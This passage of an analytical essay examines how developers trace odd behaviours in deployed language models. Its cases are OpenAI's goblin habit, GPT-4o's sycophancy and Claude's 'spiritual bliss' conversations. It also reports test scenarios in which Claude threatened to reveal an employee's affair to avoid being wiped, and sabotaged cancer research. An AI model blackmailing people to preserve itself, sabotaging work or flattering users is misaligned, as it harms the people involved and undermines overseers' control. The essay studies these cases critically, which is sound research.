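Planted causes tend to be concentrated. Nautiyal confined the bonuses to an early part of training because a test needs a cause that can be found. A natural tendency may come from small contributions throughout the data. Nautiyal reports that Camila Blank and colleagues found sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, spread so widely that they couldn't filter it out without discarding much of the training data. A method that reliably finds 20 harmful examples among 250 could be useless for tracing such a habit.

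Researchers who plant a cause know that it is in the data they search. Their tests measure how often a method finds that cause, but seldom how often it identifies a cause when the data contains none. This matters for the question of primitive decisions because a method that ranks examples always puts one first. Even if the screening model's leaning depended only on the random seed, an attribution method would still list the ten most influential examples. A better test would include such behaviours and check that the method finds no convincing cause for them.

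Natural causes are not always harder to trace. The phrase "I hope it is correct" got into Tülu 3 by accident, and more than 100,000 examples made it easy to trace. When nobody knows the answer in advance, researchers can also check whether different methods agree. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined how advocates who edit Wikipedia articles affect the values of language models. Text retrieval, influence estimates and fine-tuning with some of the data left out all indicated that the edits affected values about animal welfare but not unrelated topics. Retrieval and influence estimates may both favour text that resembles the behaviour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The fine-tuning experiment provides the strongest evidence of the three because it tested what happened when the data changed.

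## Developers' reports on odd behaviour in deployed models

A model's developers are usually best placed to trace a habit that arises naturally, because they have the training data, rewards and checkpoints. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI concluded that the habit came from a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

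### Following the goblins back to a reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. The increases alone don't show what caused them, because a new model differs from the previous one in many ways.

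The first clue came with GPT-5.4, when the creatures became more common again. ChatGPT users could then choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling the model to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions.

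Suppose that 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions, with at most one per response. The 2,500 Nerdy responses then contain 200 of them, a rate of 8 percent, while the other 97,500 contain 100, a rate of about 0.1 percent. The total of 300 is invented, but the ratio between the two rates doesn't depend on it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was therefore roughly 78 times as likely as other responses to mention a goblin. The true ratio is lower if Nerdy responses often repeated the word. People who chose the personality may also have asked more about fantasy games, but that alone could hardly explain such a large difference. The figure is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt makes the model mention goblins, but it does not show why.

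OpenAI suspected the training for the Nerdy personality, because goblins had become more common over several releases. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher.

OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets are independent, a reward with no leaning would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 only about 1 percent of the time. OpenAI looked at several rewards, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the one that stood out was the one it already had reason to suspect from the traffic figures.

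### Why the reward favoured creatures

OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward gave these answers higher scores. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. Or the word itself may have raised them. In both cases, training would make goblins more common, because the optimiser raises the probability of the whole answer, including its incidental words.

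OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the audited answers and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the word itself had raised them. The test still wouldn't explain why the habit involved goblins rather than, say, dragons, since a taste for playful metaphors would favour both.

If the Nerdy reward caused the habit, it explains a good deal, even though it is unexplained why the reward favoured the habit. There is no reason to think this preference is primitive, since software computed the scores and OpenAI could examine how it did so.

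### How the habit reached other answers

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared in responses with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt quadrupled from 2 to 8 percent, the rate without it might have risen from 0.025 to 0.1 percent. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other responses.

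We would expect transfer to produce parallel rises, but a common cause could too, such as another reward or dataset that made mentions of creatures more likely everywhere. A control run with the same training but without the Nerdy reward could separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. It measured where the mentions occurred, how the reward scored them and how the two rates changed, and inferred that the reward caused the rises.

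The inference is strong for answers with the prompt, because the reward acted on them directly. It is weaker for other answers, because habits don't always spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained copies to show one of four habits, such as saying "goblin", under one of 15 system prompts. They then measured how far each habit stayed with its prompt:

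narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A habit's narrowness is the percentage of answers that show it under the training prompt minus the percentage under other prompts. If a model says "goblin" in 95 percent of answers under its training prompt and 10 percent under others, the narrowness is 85 points. When a model learned to say "goblin" under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly stayed there. Habits tended to spread further when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was similar to its activity without any system prompt. The distance between the two had an average correlation with narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

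A habit that a model learned under one prompt also spread further when Zhao and colleagues had first taught the model a different habit without a system prompt. The kind of transfer OpenAI describes is therefore possible, but its extent depends on details of the Nerdy training that outsiders don't know. The goblin models also learned from example answers that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward that only tended to favour it.

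### What GPT-5.5 adds

OpenAI thinks that later training reinforced the habit, because some answers that mentioned creatures became training examples, and the models trained on them mentioned creatures even more. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found or how many came from models that the Nerdy reward had influenced, so this part of the account is plausible but unmeasured.

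GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which shows that the habit could now occur without the Nerdy prompt. The rise doesn't rule out the reward as the cause, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the habit. Its training may still have included the reward, and its training examples certainly included the creatures. The rise therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the reward.

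OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. The model's training had not changed, so the drop confirms that the prompt triggered the mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out data with creature words. If future models rarely mention goblins, that won't settle what caused the habit either, because filtering could suppress the word whatever the cause.

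### Flattery after several changes at once

An earlier case had several possible causes. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after completing the rollout. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's later, fuller account to a good report on a service outage.

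The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements.

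The answers became more balanced when OpenAI went back to the old version, so something in the update caused the difference. To find out which changes were responsible, OpenAI would have had to train models with different combinations of them. It says that each change had looked beneficial alone, but none of its tests before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. One change alone could therefore have caused the flattery without anyone noticing, and the idea that the combination was necessary remains a conjecture.

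User approval may have both contributed to the problem and hidden it. The new reward included user ratings, and OpenAI also relied on users' reactions when it tried the update on a small group, who liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

### Blackmail and stories about hostile AI

Anthropic did retrain models when it investigated why Claude resorted to blackmail in tests. In one fictional scenario, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some versions threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

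1. Claude's training in good behaviour accidentally rewarded such actions.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training.
3. The safety training had gaps, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the third is largely responsible. At the time, the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave Claude tools and a task to carry out alone. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour to the character "Claude" and that other names brought out older expectations about AI.

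Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model first on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This is good evidence that such texts reduce blackmail. It is much weaker evidence that stories about hostile AIs caused the blackmail, because enough good examples might outweigh a tendency from any source. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which Anthropic says it believes the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil. A direct test would repeat the pretraining without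 that text, but Kutasov and colleagues report no such run.

Their case against the first two explanations also has a gap. They point out that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the extra documents. But they used only training tasks that targeted harmlessness, because these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The result doesn't rule out that other parts of Claude 4's training, such as coding, had encouraged blackmail.

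In further experiments, the effect of training depended heavily on what the examples contained. Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting similar temptations reduced average misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. An investigator who only counted examples of good and bad behaviour in the training data would miss this difference.

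### Conversations that turned spiritual

Anthropic has also reported a behaviour without giving a cause. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on pre-release tests, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. Most then moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and often to Sanskrit, emojis or blank space that represented silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

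Anthropic used the name "spiritual bliss" attractor state for a spiritual phase in conversations between two copies of Claude. Claude also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, in which it had a specific and sometimes harmful task. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

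According to Anthropic, the behaviour emerged "without intentional training". This describes the developers' aims rather than the cause, since OpenAI did not intend to train the goblin behaviour either. Anthropic asked Claude to interpret the transcripts. Claude described them with wonder and recognised much in them, but a model's comments on its own behaviour are poor evidence of what caused it. The system card mentions no comparison of checkpoints and no retraining to find the source.

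Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares these conversations to repeatedly passing a picture through an image model, which often ends in a caricature. Each copy of Claude responds to the other's last message, so a slight leaning could grow with every turn. If each message were 10 percent more effusive than the one before, effusiveness would increase about 17-fold over 30 turns. This could explain why the copies reach an extreme, and it fits the mild endings after seven turns. It doesn't explain why they drift towards spirituality rather than another subject. The source of that leaning is unknown, but Anthropic describes hardly any search for it, so the case doesn't support the view that the leaning is primitive.

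### Who can check these accounts

Outsiders could check some of what triggers the mentions of goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so users could count mentions of goblins with and without it. But they cannot inspect the reward, the example answers or the traffic figures, and they can no longer select the Nerdy personality.

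Even a simple count of a model's verbal tics can be difficult to repeat. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, warn that developers may change a model without changing the name customers use to access it. In September 2026, for example, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version that repeated itself less, under the same name. Wu and colleagues also found few comparable measurements of tics in the newest models. User complaints can't replace such measurements, because nobody knows how many conversations did not contain the tic.

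Experiments on other models, like those of Zhao and colleagues, can test whether OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but not whether it is true of OpenAI's models. An independent investigator would need access to the reward and the training data to test that. Independence matters because a small reward that OpenAI has already removed is a more comfortable explanation for the company than a general weakness in its training.

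### Which cases developers publish

Many of the published cases concern behaviour that the public had already noticed, so they are not a random sample. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, on Codex's instruction not to mention creatures. He assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its account the next day. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he and a colleague had seen behaviour like that discussed there in transcripts circulating online, although he first encountered it himself in the company's experiments.

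Developers are also more likely to publish solved cases than unsolved ones, because a company that has found a cause has more to report. Suppose a developer investigates 20 quirks and finds the cause of five. If it publishes four of the solved cases and one of the 15 unsolved ones, readers see a success rate of 80 percent when the real rate is 25 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual numbers, so we can't use published successes to estimate how many quirks developers could trace. The "spiritual bliss" case shows that developers do sometimes publish unsolved cases, at least striking ones.

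Some quirks may never be investigated because users don't notice them. Mentions of goblins are easy to spot in a single answer and to count across millions. But the screening model's preference for the first-named applicant shows only when someone compares many decisions, so a recruiter who reads one plausible recommendation at a time would see nothing to report.
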